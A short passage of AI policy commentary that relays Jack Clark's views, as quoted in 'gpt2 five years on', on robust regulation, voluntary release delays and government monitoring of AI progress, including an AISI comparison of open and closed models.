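In the passage that *gpt2 five years on* quotes, Clark recommends that policymakers choose a few ideas that are good in all futures over a confident bet on one future. He also warns that proposals built around a particular risk tend to give a regulator a lot of power, and that governments rarely hand power back. One company's decision to wait has the advantage that the company can reverse it as soon as it looks mistaken. But the company can also reverse it when a competitor catches up, which makes it unreliable.

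According to Willison, Clark still stands by part of the GPT-2 team's 2019 position, the recommendation that governments monitor how AI spreads, how it affects society and how fast its abilities progress. AISI's comparison of open and closed models is an example of such monitoring, and it gives defenders a rough deadline of four to seven months.
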